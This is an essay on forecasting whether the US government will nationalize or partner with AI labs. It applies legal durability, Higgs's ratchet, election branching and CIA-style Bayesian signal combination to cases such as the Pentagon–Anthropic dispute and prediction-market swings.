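Executive orders look safer in the general record than in the table. Presidents have formally revoked only about a quarter of them. But many orders deal with routine matters that no successor cares about, and new presidents seek out the ones they dislike. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) studied revocations between 1937 and 2013 and found support for a theory that an order's lifespan depends on both its features and later changes in the political climate. An AI order that the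 two parties fight over is more likely to be revoked than the average order, so 55% seems a fair compromise between the general record and the revocation of Order 14110.

Agency rules should last longer, because withdrawing one properly takes a formal procedure, but this gave the Diffusion Rule little protection. The Biden administration published the rule, which limited chip exports, in January 2025, days before leaving office. In May, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime. A rule that companies had followed for years would have had more defenders.

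Actions that move people or property are harder to reverse than actions that only give instructions. President Biden paused construction of the wall on the Mexican border in 2021, but the barrier already built still stands. Executive orders that directly move or reassign government assets or staff are about nine percentage points less likely to be revoked than other orders. If an order brought a lab's researchers to a secure federal site, a later president could quickly cancel it, but the government would still have the building and possibly copies of the models.

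Statutes do change, though usually slowly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly over nuclear technology. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to build and run reactors under federal licenses, but kept nuclear weapons in government hands. Under the working definitions for AI, civilian reactors moved from nationalization to something like partnership. That change took eight years, so it would have fallen outside a three-year forecast made in 1946.

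A statute does little to protect a takeover when two parties disagree about it and either can pass laws alone, as happened with British steel. A Labour government brought the main steel companies into public ownership in February 1951. The Conservatives won the election that October, passed a law in 1953 to sell the companies back, and spent years finding buyers. Labour returned to power in 1964 and nationalized the industry again in 1967. A 1950 forecast that the state would own the steel industry would have been right for 1952, mostly wrong for 1960 and right for 1970. Such a cycle would be harder to repeat in the United States, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

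The ranking by legal form may also overstate how much legal form itself matters. Foster argues in *Persistent unilateral action* that presidents often act alone when the groups demanding a policy are too weak to get a statute, and that the same weakness makes the policy easy to reverse. Statutes would then last partly because strong groups wanted them. An executive action can survive if it creates its own supporters. *Persistent unilateral action* cites the example of the first Trump administration's failure to depart from the Obama Justice Department's lax stance on cannabis.

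A forecaster should ask who would fight to keep a control. If the leading labs found that federal licensing kept smaller rivals out of the market, they might defend an executive order they had initially opposed. Even an agency rule could disappear quickly if nobody outside the White House gained from it.

### Eighteen years of temporary control

The government's control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders, has lasted much longer than its architects suggested. In July 2008 Congress created the Federal Housing Finance Agency and authorized it to put the companies into conservatorship, in which the agency takes over the powers of directors and shareholders. The agency did so on September 6, 2008, with the consent of both boards. Its control has continued through four changes of president, each of which also changed the party in the White House.

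The second Trump administration set out to end the conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Bloomberg's *Fannie, Freddie IPO Under Trump Far From a Sure Thing* (2025) reported a December 2025 estimate of a roughly one-in-three chance that this would not be finished before Trump left office. Critical steps, such as revising the companies' capital requirements, would take "months if not years". Both companies were still in conservatorship in October 2026. In November, *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus, 2026) described the effort as having collapsed.

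A president may want to give up government control of a company and still fail. The conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac continues unless someone ends it, and ending it raises a dispute over money. If officials put off that dispute, the government stays in control. The investor Bill Ackman, whose fund has a stake in the companies, argues that they have paid the Treasury $300 billion against the $191 billion it advanced during the financial crisis, and that the government should treat the debt as repaid.

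A takeover of an insolvent AI lab could last for the same reasons. For any new control, forecasters should check whether it stays in force if nobody acts. A permit requirement with no end date does, even when the president is distracted or Congress is deadlocked, but one that expires after two years has to be renewed.

### Higgs's ratchet

The economist Robert Higgs offers a general reason to expect some control to survive. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argues that governments gain powers in wars and depressions and afterwards give up only part of them. Coyne's *The Legacy of Robert Higgs* describes the five stages of this ratchet: normal growth before the crisis, rapid expansion, a peak, retrenchment, and normal growth again from a higher level.

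The ratchet is the difference between the government's power after a crisis and the power it would have had by then without one, which may also have grown. Suppose Washington has 10 powers over an industry and would have gained 2 more over the next few years anyway. If a crisis raises the total to 30 and it then falls back to 18, the ratchet is 6 powers, the difference between 18 and 12.

Higgs separates the scale of government, such as its budget and staff, from its scope, meaning the range of decisions it can make. A country can fight a war by paying soldiers whatever it takes to recruit them, which increases scale, or by drafting them, which increases scope. He thinks governments choose commands such as the draft partly because they hide the cost. Taxpayers notice a bill for higher military pay, but the income a draftee gives up does not appear in any budget. By the same logic, a president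 short of money might prefer to order a lab to reserve its chips for the government rather than ask Congress for money to pay the market price.

After the crisis, new agencies and the people who benefit from them resist cuts. Higgs puts more weight on a change in beliefs. Citizens who feared government control see that elections still happen and newspapers still publish, so they object less the next time, and officials have learned how to run the controls.

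The strongest objections concern the evidence from spending. In *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?* (1993), Holcombe examined US federal spending since 1800 and found apparent ratchets after the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression. After allowing for war-related spending and for the fact that each year's spending tends to resemble the last, he could clearly identify only the ratchets of the First World War and the Depression. Both were closely associated with a general acceleration in government growth early in the century, which might have had another cause.

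Tyler Cowen, another economist, objected that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet built one of the largest governments in the developed world. Bryan Caplan, who had believed this for years before seeing the figures, replied on Econlib (2014) that Sweden had a crisis even though it did not fight. Its government spending jumped by 25 percentage points of national output in the Second World War, against 35 in the United States. Cowen answered in the comments that Swedish spending then returned to its long-run trend, which counts against a ratchet. Caplan thought the trend itself had changed in the 1930s. Another reader pointed out that the answer depends on where the trend line starts.

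More recent data partly support Higgs. *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending* (Hercowitz and Strawczynski, 2004) found that in rich countries from 1975 to 1998, government spending rose as a share of the economy during recessions and only partly fell back during expansions. This explained some of the share's long-term rise, but the study covered ordinary recessions and did not measure powers of command.

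Higgs thinks most of this debate misses his point. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he says the most important legacies of a crisis are institutional and ideological. He cites a biography of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war from 1940 to 1945, that says wartime service gave a generation of ambitious Americans contacts and a taste for power, which they took back to their law offices and universities. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a determined observer can find some lasting influence after any crisis.

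Higgs also limits his claim to the period since the Progressive Era of the early twentieth century, when he thinks Americans became willing to accept such controls. A crisis alone is evidently not enough to produce them, since the federal government hardly responded to the depression of the 1890s, which was nearly as severe as that of the 1930s.

The history of takeovers fits a modest version of the argument. The government gave the railroads back in 1920, but Congress also strengthened federal regulation of them. Ownership and direct command receded, but a smaller set of powers remained. For AI, this suggests that an emergency takeover in 2027 should raise the forecast of partnership in 2030 more than many people would expect, and the forecast of nationalization less.

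Order 14110 can be read the same way. The Cairo Review argues that the order normalized the idea that the state should have exceptional visibility into advanced models. Trump revoked it, ending the duty to report, but less than a year and a half later he signed an order inviting labs to show officials their models early. However, AI had become much better at cyberattacks in the meantime, so the government might have wanted to see the new models even without Biden's order.

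### When control follows the governing party

A rival view is that each party removes the other's controls and imposes its own. US policy on foreign aid and abortion has followed this pattern for decades. President Reagan barred aid to foreign organizations that provide abortions, Clinton lifted the ban, George W. Bush restored it, Obama lifted it, Trump restored and expanded it, and Biden lifted it again. The president's party was the best predictor of whether the ban would be in force in a given year, and knowing past policy improved the prediction little.

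AI may not follow this pattern, because both Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders support public stakes in the labs. That makes it harder to forecast policy mainly from who wins in 2028 and what that party wants. If both parties came to favor stakes, a change of party would be less likely to reverse them and more likely to produce them where none existed. In the earlier example, lowering the chance of reversal from 40% to 20% and raising the chance of a fresh start from 10% to 20% would lift the "in force" forecast from 25% to 38%.

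But the agreement may be weaker than it looks. Sanders, an independent, wants a 50% stake in each company, while the deal under discussion with OpenAI is for 5%. Tech Times lists several of supporters' arguments, including that the public should share the profits because public research helped create the models, and that a stake would give the government leverage over how companies use them. A president persuaded only by the profit argument would be satisfied with non-voting shares, which give the government no vote in how the labs are run, while one who wanted leverage would ask for voting shares.

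Neither man will necessarily shape his side's policy after 2028. Trump cannot run again, and many free-market conservatives oppose government ownership. Techdirt complains that technology investors who denounced Biden's much weaker AI policies have not objected to Trump's interest in acquiring shares. This is one critic's impression, but if it is right, their tolerance depends partly on who is president, and they might fight a Democratic administration that tried to use the shares Trump had acquired.

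Sanders's legislation shows how far apart the two sides are on control. In September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to his office's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor leading systems throughout their development and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison.

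The bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That is close to what many people mean by AGI, and on the day of the announcement OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new model, Astra, might qualify as AGI. The ban could therefore apply to products already on sale.

Even so, the bill would probably create a partnership under the working definitions. Officials could forbid a lab to train a model, but the summary describes no power to make it train one. The bill also differs from the nuclear monopoly of 1946, which stopped private companies from building bombs so that only the government could. A ban on any "person or entity" would leave little for the government to take over. The bill has not become law.

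### Elections as branch points

An election is unusual among signposts because forecasters know its date years ahead. They can write a separate forecast for each possible result and average the forecasts, weighting each by the probability of that result. After the election, they keep the forecast for the result that happened.

Suppose each party has an even chance of winning the 2028 presidential election. A Democratic president would have a 55% chance of undoing a permission rule inherited from Trump, and a Republican a 25% chance. If Trump left no such rule, a Democrat would have a 15% chance of adopting one before 2030, and a Republican a 5% chance. These figures average to the 40% and 10% in the earlier example.

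| Chance that the rule is in force in 2030 | Democrat wins | Republican wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the rule exists in January 2029 | 45% | 75% | 60% |
| If it does not | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| If nobody yet knows | 24% | 26% | 25% |

In the bottom row, the winner's party hardly matters because Democrats are more likely to remove Trump's rule but also more likely to write their own. Once it is clear whether the rule exists, the election becomes far more informative. A forecaster who looked only at the bottom row in 2026 might wrongly decide to ignore the 2028 election.

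The November 2026 midterms were an earlier branch point. In March, ArcaMax reported on another Sanders bill, written with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, that would pause new data centers until Congress had regulated AI. The bill was unlikely to advance while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats hoped to win back one or both chambers, and they went on to win the midterms.

A forecaster could have prepared for this with two rows, again with invented numbers. A committee vote on a ban on superintelligence by the end of 2028 might have had a 5% chance if Republicans won and a 40% chance if Democrats did. An enacted ban might have had only a 1% or 2% chance, respectively, because Trump could veto it and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. The Democratic victory therefore made a committee vote much more likely but less informative, because a vote that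 would have required Republican support before the midterms may now reflect only the change in majority.

The period around an election needs its own forecast, because a president may act differently when the other party is about to inherit the government's powers over AI labs. Ackman made this argument about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in October 2026. *Democrats could weaponize Fannie and Freddie in future, says Ackman* (McAlinden, 2026) reports that he called their release "politically critical" before Trump's term ends, because a Democratic administration could use its influence over who gets a mortgage against Republicans. A president with a veto over AI releases might give it up before leaving for the same reason, or might try to make it harder to remove by writing it into long contracts or moving staff. The mortgage plan collapsed a few weeks after Ackman's interview, which suggests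 that fear of a successor is not always enough to make a government give up control.

### Signposts that depend on one official

Some signposts would lose most of their meaning if one person changed jobs. Bill Pulte heads the agency that controls Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. When he took on a second post as intelligence chief in June 2026, shares in both companies fell, even though neither their finances nor the law had changed since the day before. Martinez (2026) reported in *Fannie, Freddie shares dip as Pulte's added role raises questions* that analysts expected the extra job to delay privatization further, but said this could change if Pulte formally left the housing agency.

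Forecasts about AI labs have the same weakness. Trump's remarks on equity stakes expressed one man's views, and his administration withdrew its executive order on advanced models in May 2026, then issued a modified version days later. In February he told federal agencies in general to stop using Anthropic's technology, but by June the National Security Agency was reportedly using the company's most capable model. Either the instruction had exceptions or it had lost some of its force.

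A forecaster can discount such a signpost by averaging the forecasts that would follow if the official stayed and if the official left, weighted by the probability of each. Suppose an adviser to the president announces a plan to put a lab under federal direction. If the adviser keeps the job until 2030, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises a 10% forecast of nationalization to 25%. If the adviser leaves, the plan is dropped and the forecast returns to 10%. With a 40% chance that the adviser stays, the forecast should rise to 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 10%, or 16%, which is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 1.7.

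The discount should shrink as other people commit to the plan. If the only evidence is the adviser's speech, the adviser's successor could drop the plan by never mentioning it again, but would have to stop something already under way if Congress has funded it or a second agency has hired staff for it.

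## Combining signals that point in different directions

After discounting each signal for false alarms and for officials who may leave, a forecaster has to combine the signals, some of which will conflict. Suppose officials order a lab to pause a line of research, then take direct charge of the remaining work themselves. In the same month, the administration lets another leading lab sell a large block of shares to foreign investors, which a government planning a takeover would be unlikely to allow.

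### Multiplying and rescaling

The calculation is the same as with one signal, except that the forecaster multiplies each prior by the chance of every signal before rescaling:

probability of an end state = (prior × chance of signal 1 × chance of signal 2 × …) ÷ sum of these products for all end states

Below, the priors and the chances of the order come from the earlier example of the 2026 events, but the chances of the sale are invented.

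| End state | Prior | Chance of the order | Chance of the sale | Product | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalization | 10% | 30% | 20% | 0.60% | 24% |
| Partnership | 55% | 6% | 50% | 1.65% | 66% |
| Arm's-length relation | 35% | 1% | 70% | 0.245% | 10% |

The order alone would have raised the probability of nationalization to 45%, and the sale brings it back to 24%. Most of the lost probability goes to partnership. The sale is more likely under an arm's-length relation, but the order had already almost ruled that out. The result is the same whichever signal comes first.

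Logarithms make the conflict easier to see. For any two end states, the rule becomes a sum:

log(new odds) = log(old odds) + log(ratio of signal 1) + log(ratio of signal 2) + …

With logarithms to base 2, each point doubles the odds. The order is five times as likely under nationalization as under partnership, which adds 2.3 points. The sale is only 0.4 times as likely, which subtracts 1.3. The net gain is one point, so the odds of nationalization against partnership double, from 10:55 to 20:55. The total weight of the signals matters, not the number on each side. One signal with a ratio of 8 (three points) outweighs two with a ratio of 1/2 (minus one point each).

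### Zlotnick's case for the method

The CIA tested this kind of calculation between 1967 and 1976. *A Theorem for Prediction*, Zlotnick's article from the beginning of that period, explains the idea with poker chips. A box contains either 60% red chips and 40% blue or the reverse, and a student tries to find out which by drawing chips and putting each one back. Every red chip multiplies the odds of the mostly red box by 1.5, and every blue chip divides them by 1.5. After 12 red and 8 blue, only the four extra reds count, and the odds are about 5 to 1. After 56 red and 44 blue, they are about 130 to 1. Students at the University of Michigan became more confident as they drew more chips, but much less than the formula justified.

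Other subjects read a series of events, gave each one a likelihood ratio, and judged whether the events pointed to peace or to one of five kinds of war. When their ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 for a war, their overall judgment was typically only 2 to 1. When the ratios implied 19 to 1 for peace, their overall judgment was about 6 to 1. Zlotnick, a CIA analyst at the time, concluded that analysts should judge the separate items and use the formula to combine them.

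The chip experiment supports this advice better than the war scenarios do. Each draw from a box is independent evidence, so the students were too cautious. Events in a crisis often provide overlapping evidence, and a subject who noticed the overlap would have been right to give odds well below 19 to 1.

The CIA also replayed the months before the Cuban missile crisis, starting in January 1962 with odds of 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union soon shipping strategic missiles to Cuba. The evidence shortened the odds to 3 to 1 against by mid-September, when the real intelligence estimate was also that missiles were unlikely. The odds were even by the end of the first week of October, shortly before photographs showed the missiles. But the people who chose the ratios in 1967 knew the missiles had been shipped, which made it hard to rate the evidence as they would have at the time.

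Not every report was accurate, so each item's ratio was raised to the power of a reliability rating between 0 and 1. Signs of friction between Cuba and Moscow counted slightly against the missiles, with a ratio of 1/1.2 and a reliability of 0.8. Hints from Cubans about a new military capability counted for them, with a ratio of 1.5 and a reliability of 0.5. Together these two items raised the odds by 6%. For a signal with a ratio of 3 and a reliability of 0.4, this method would raise a 10% forecast to 15%. Averaging the forecasts with and without the signal, weighted 0.4 and 0.6, as in the earlier example of a president's adviser, gives 16%.

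An analyst who rates a report as unreliable because its claim seems implausible can count the prior twice. Before 1962, agents and refugees had made more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba, and aerial photography had confirmed none of them. To avoid double-counting when judging a new report, Zlotnick asked how much more often such unconfirmed reports would appear if missiles were coming than if they were not. A forecaster can ask the same question about an anonymous story of a secret plan to seize a lab.

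### Fisk and Schweitzer's live tests

Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes a test conducted before the outcome was known. In August 1969, several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. The CIA asked six senior analysts from six offices to estimate the probability of a Soviet nuclear attack during September. Their answers on August 30 were 20%, 20%, 25%, 35%, 40% and 85%.

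Each week the analysts gave a new, intuitive estimate of the chance of an attack and listed the events that had influenced them. The lists were merged and duplicates combined. Each analyst then estimated the chance that each event had really happened, and how likely the event would be if an attack was coming and if it wasn't. A modified form of Bayes' rule turned those answers into a second estimate, which became the prior for the following week.

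No attack came, so the lower estimates were closer to the truth. For five of the six analysts, the calculated estimate was always lower than the intuitive one. For Analyst B, who had started at 85%, the formula gave a higher figure than intuition every week, which made the least accurate of the six forecasts even less accurate. Bringing 85% down to 20% takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 1/23, and a few weeks of ordinary news may not contain evidence that strong.

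Fisk thought the method's main benefit was the record it left, and did not claim to have proved that the method forecasts better. Before the experiment, analysts accused each other of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check. The record let anyone see that Analyst B considered Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin's September visit to Beijing irrelevant, while Analyst E considered it strong evidence against war.

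Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes a later and longer program. The CIA's Office of Political Research produced regular reports on a possible North Vietnamese offensive, and on fighting between the Soviet Union and China and between Israel and its neighbors. The Middle East series ran from autumn 1974 to June 1976 and used four hypotheses about the next 30 days: Syria would lead an attack on Israel, Israel would attack, Egypt would abandon its disengagement agreement, or there would be no major hostilities. The analysts generally began by giving "no major hostilities" a probability between 70% and 95%.

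Most items changed the forecast only a little. In a simplified example, an Israeli minister describes the economy as one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks this remark is 99% likely if Israel is planning an attack on Syria and 80% likely if it isn't, so a 10% forecast rises to 12%. Schweitzer found that many small items could together outweigh a large one, and that the calculation moved toward "no hostilities" earlier than the analysts' intuition did.

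A single 0% would eliminate a hypothesis permanently, whatever happened next, so the program's coordinators replaced zeros with very small numbers. Some analysts disliked where their line on the chart was heading and adjusted their ratings to move it. The office stopped putting names on the lines and gave the analysts a separate chart for their hunches.

None of the hostilities in the three series took place during the periods studied. The live tests, including Fisk's experiment, therefore covered only events that didn't happen, and a method that always moved toward "nothing will happen" would have passed them all. Zlotnick explains in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* that this is hard to avoid, because next week's situation is usually much like today's and researchers need many tests to catch a few surprises. Forecasts of nationalization have the same problem, since a method can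 look accurate for years before it is tested on a first takeover.

### When three reports are one fact

Multiplication is correct only if the signals are independent within each end state. This means that a forecaster who already knew which end state was coming would learn nothing about one signal from another.

Suppose a forecaster starts at 10% and reads three reports of preparations for a takeover, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. The forecaster then sees an opposing signal with a ratio of 1/2.

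| | Three independent reports | Three reports of one fact |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 10% | 10% |
| After the three reports | 75% | 25% |
| After the opposing signal | 60% | 14% |

If the three newspaper reports are independent, the odds of a takeover rise from 1:9 to 27:9. If they all relied on the same official, the odds rise only to 3:9. The opposing signal halves the odds in either case, but a forecaster who treats the reports as independent still thinks a takeover is more likely than not, while one who treats them as a single source gives it about one chance in seven.

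Real signals are usually only partly independent. The general solution is to estimate how likely each signal is under an end state, given the signals already counted. A second report from a source who partly relied on the first might then get a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 3, and a third might get 1.1. Together, the three reports would raise the forecast to 35%, and the opposing signal would then lower it to 22%.

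The CIA's analysts mostly dealt with overlap by merging items. One of Fisk's analysts listed a Soviet diplomatic probe of American reactions to a war, and another listed a war-related contact between American and Soviet officials. These were the same event, so the master list had one entry. Zlotnick treated repeated broadcasts on one propaganda theme as a single item, because counting each report would give too much weight to whatever got the most coverage. *The Role of Plausible Reasoning Within Military Intelligence* (Blunt, Luckie and colleagues, 1967), a study for the US Navy, lists dependence between data among the main obstacles to using Bayes' rule, along with choosing hypotheses and numbers.

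Signals can also overlap when one hypothesis covers several different situations. In an example of Zlotnick's, a large country threatens a small neighbor and then moves troops to the border. The hypothesis "no invasion" covers both heavy pressure and ordinary relations, but the threats have already made ordinary relations very unlikely by the time the troops move. A country applying heavy pressure would also move troops, so the movement no longer helps to show whether an invasion is coming.

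The same thing can happen with threats against AI labs. Suppose that if no takeover is coming, there is a 20% chance that officials are using pressure to win concessions and an 80% chance that relations are calm. In any given period, the chance of a threat is 80% if a takeover is coming, 70% if officials are using pressure and 5% if relations are calm. The first threat has a likelihood ratio of 4.4 in favor of a takeover. After it, pressure is much more likely than calm if no takeover is coming, so a second threat has a ratio of only 1.4 and a third about 1.2. Adding partnership as a separate end state helps because forecasters then consider the pressure explanation from the start.

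### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic generated hundreds of headlines, many of which seemed to contradict each other. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute's first months in detail. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

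On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. The designation would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, while using the Act would treat it as essential to national security.

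Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on them, such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He signed the formal determination on March 3. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo justified the designation, sent Anthropic's chief executive new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

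Parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April, White House officials discussed possible collaboration on Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it.

Two courts then reached different results under different laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation Hegseth had made under a military procurement law. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given it a proper chance to respond. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

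On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a separate exclusion of Anthropic under a broader 2018 law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the decision as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. The majority in the 2–1 opinion, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), held that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive. Anthropic cannot switch Claude off remotely, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon will need new versions. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

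On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In mid-November, Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed the case as ongoing. On November 20, Morse expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Calculating a base rate would also require the number of similar requests that the court refused.

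### What to count, and in which direction

Much of this evidence amounts to one signal, because Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement, the formal determination and the decisions of about a dozen agencies to cut off Claude all followed from Anthropic's refusal to accept one contract clause. Once the president had told every agency to stop using Claude, the Treasury's compliance was unsurprising. A forecaster who gave the ultimatum and each of those four developments a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would go from 10% to 46% on the basis of a single dispute.

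Excluding a supplier could make a takeover more or less likely, but the Anthropic case suggests less likely. A government that wanted to run Anthropic would have little reason to remove Claude from its own systems. The US government had a legal tool for compelling the company and chose a different one. Hegseth also told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time, so the government had less need to take over Anthropic.

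On the other hand, the exclusion shows that officials will punish a lab for refusing their terms. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals ruling, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a company cannot both supply a vital military tool and keep control over its lawful uses. An administration that agreed would want binding terms from every lab, and if the labs resisted, it might seek more direct control over them.

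On balance, the exclusion seems to be modest evidence against nationalization. It seems more likely to lead the other labs to partnership than to nationalization, because a company can accept binding terms and stay private. The table reduces the dispute to three events and gives an illustrative probability for each, assuming any events above it have already happened.

| Signal | Chance if nationalization | Chance if partnership | Chance if arm's-length | Forecast afterwards, in the same order |
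|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon threatens to exclude or compel Anthropic | 40% | 30% | 15% | 16%, 64%, 20% |
| After a refusal, it chooses exclusion | 40% | 60% | 70% | 11%, 65%, 24% |
| Agencies adopt Anthropic's next model anyway | 70% | 70% | 50% | 11%, 70%, 19% |

The ultimatum raises the probability of nationalization from 10% to 16%, but the government's choice to exclude Anthropic removes most of that increase. Its continued use of Anthropic's models suggests that it finds them hard to give up, which is a reason for either a takeover or a lasting partnership. Overall, the dispute changes the forecast of nationalization by about one percentage point. It mainly moves probability from an arm's-length relationship to partnership.

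### Threats as bargaining moves

The first row treats the ultimatum as evidence of what officials intend, but a threat can also change what happens. Zlotnick's example is President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against placing strategic missiles in Cuba, which Kennedy gave to make missiles less likely. An analyst who updated mechanically would raise the odds of missiles, because Kennedy was more likely to give such warnings if missiles were on their way.

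Hegseth's ultimatum also points in both directions. It showed that he was willing to consider compulsion, but he issued it to get a signature that would make compulsion unnecessary.

If a company could end a threat by agreeing to something short of a takeover, the threat is mostly evidence about what officials are demanding. Anthropic could have ended the threat it faced by accepting the clause, and Michael was still exchanging drafts after the formal determination. A threat that no contract could end, such as an announcement that no private company should hold the most capable models, would be much better evidence of nationalization.

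A threat made as a bargaining tactic can still lead to a takeover. An official who makes a public threat may feel obliged to carry it out if the company refuses, and the Pentagon did carry out one of its two threats. A forecaster should therefore estimate separately whether the company will agree and what officials will do if it doesn't.

For evidence that changes the outcome, Zlotnick recommends imagining that the odds were even beforehand and asking what they would be now, which gives the likelihood ratio. This approach suits court rulings because they can affect the outcome without revealing the White House's plans. Lin's decision makes it a little harder for officials to coerce a lab, so it might lower even odds of nationalization to 0.9 to 1. The appeals ruling makes coercion a little easier, so it might raise even odds to 1.1 to 1. Together, the rulings barely change the forecast. A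 rehearing could change that, although both cases are about excluding a company and neither decides whether the government may take one over.

### Events that fail to happen

The Soviet Union did not call up its reserves in September 1969. Fisk's experiment counted this as an event, because an army about to start a major war would probably have called them up. This kind of evidence is easy to miss in the news, because reporters write about what happened.

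Schweitzer's group therefore added an item to its list when needed, estimating how likely it was under each hypothesis that only these events would occur and be seen. A forecaster of nationalization could add the same item every few months. By the end of November 2026, for example, no agency was known to have asked Congress for money to run a lab, and no lab was known to have received an order to hand over control. Suppose the chance of seeing neither event by then was 80% if nationalization was coming, 90% under partnership and 95% under an arm's-length relation. The forecast of nationalization would fall from 11% back to 10%.

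The Pentagon's decision not to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February does not belong in that item, because the forecast already includes it. The Pentagon made a single decision when it chose to exclude the company instead of compelling it.

### A price that rose from 18% to 64%

Even people with money at stake can give too much weight to news. Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence* (2026) describes a contract on whether the US government would take a stake in OpenAI before 2027. Its price rose from 18% to 64% over three days in early June. Trump had just called the idea "a beautiful thing", while Sanders and OpenAI's Sam Altman were promoting their own versions of it.

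The price soon fell back to about 20%. The similar Polymarket contract stood at 16% in mid-July, even after the report of talks about a 5% stake.

Going from 18% to 64% requires a likelihood ratio of 8, meaning that week's news would have to be eight times as likely if a purchase was coming by December 31 as if it wasn't. Altman's lobbying was more than a year old, so a price of 18% should already have reflected it. Sanders had no power to arrange a purchase and instead wanted a tax that companies would pay in shares. The president's support was the important new fact, but a purchase would probably still need an act of Congress, an agreed price and the cooperation of OpenAI's other investors. If traders had given Trump's remark a ratio of 2 and ignored the rest, the price would have risen to about 31%.

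The rise to 64% was probably an overreaction, though the later fall does not prove it. If prices are accurate forecasts, a contract at 18% will reach 64% at most 28% of the time (18 ÷ 64), because otherwise 18% would have been too low. From 64%, it will fall to 20% at most 45% of the time. A contract should therefore make both moves at most about one time in eight.

Thin trading may explain part of it. In May, Orrery's *Will the US federal government take a stake in OpenAI?* showed the Polymarket contract at 13% with only about $3,000 of visible orders, so a small trade could have moved the price a lot. Prices also swung after the Pentagon's announcement about Anthropic. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that one market's estimate of the company's value at its stock-market debut fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two.

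A forecaster who uses a price as evidence should wait a few days after big news and should not count both the price and the news that moved it.

### Invented numbers and false precision

Critics of the CIA's method objected that its inputs were opinions. The chance of drawing a red poker chip is known, but nobody knows whether the chance of an ultimatum under the partnership hypothesis is 30% or 15%. Multiplying several such guesses produces an answer that looks far more exact than any of them. Schweitzer acknowledged this danger and thought users needed constant reminders that the numbers were approximate.

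Defenders replied that analysts who use only words disagree just as much, but nobody can see where. Zlotnick also proposed running the calculation several times with different figures. The exact figures don't matter much if the conclusion stays the same, and if it changes, the analysts know which judgment to argue about.

The table does this for the three-item account of the Anthropic dispute, changing one assumption at a time.

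| Changed assumption | Nationalization | Partnership | Arm's-length relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 70% | 19% |
| Exclusion has a 20% chance under nationalization | 6% | 74% | 20% |
| Exclusion favors nationalization (60%, 50%, 40%) | 20% | 68% | 12% |
| Prior for nationalization is 4% | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| Prior for nationalization is 25% | 28% | 57% | 15% |

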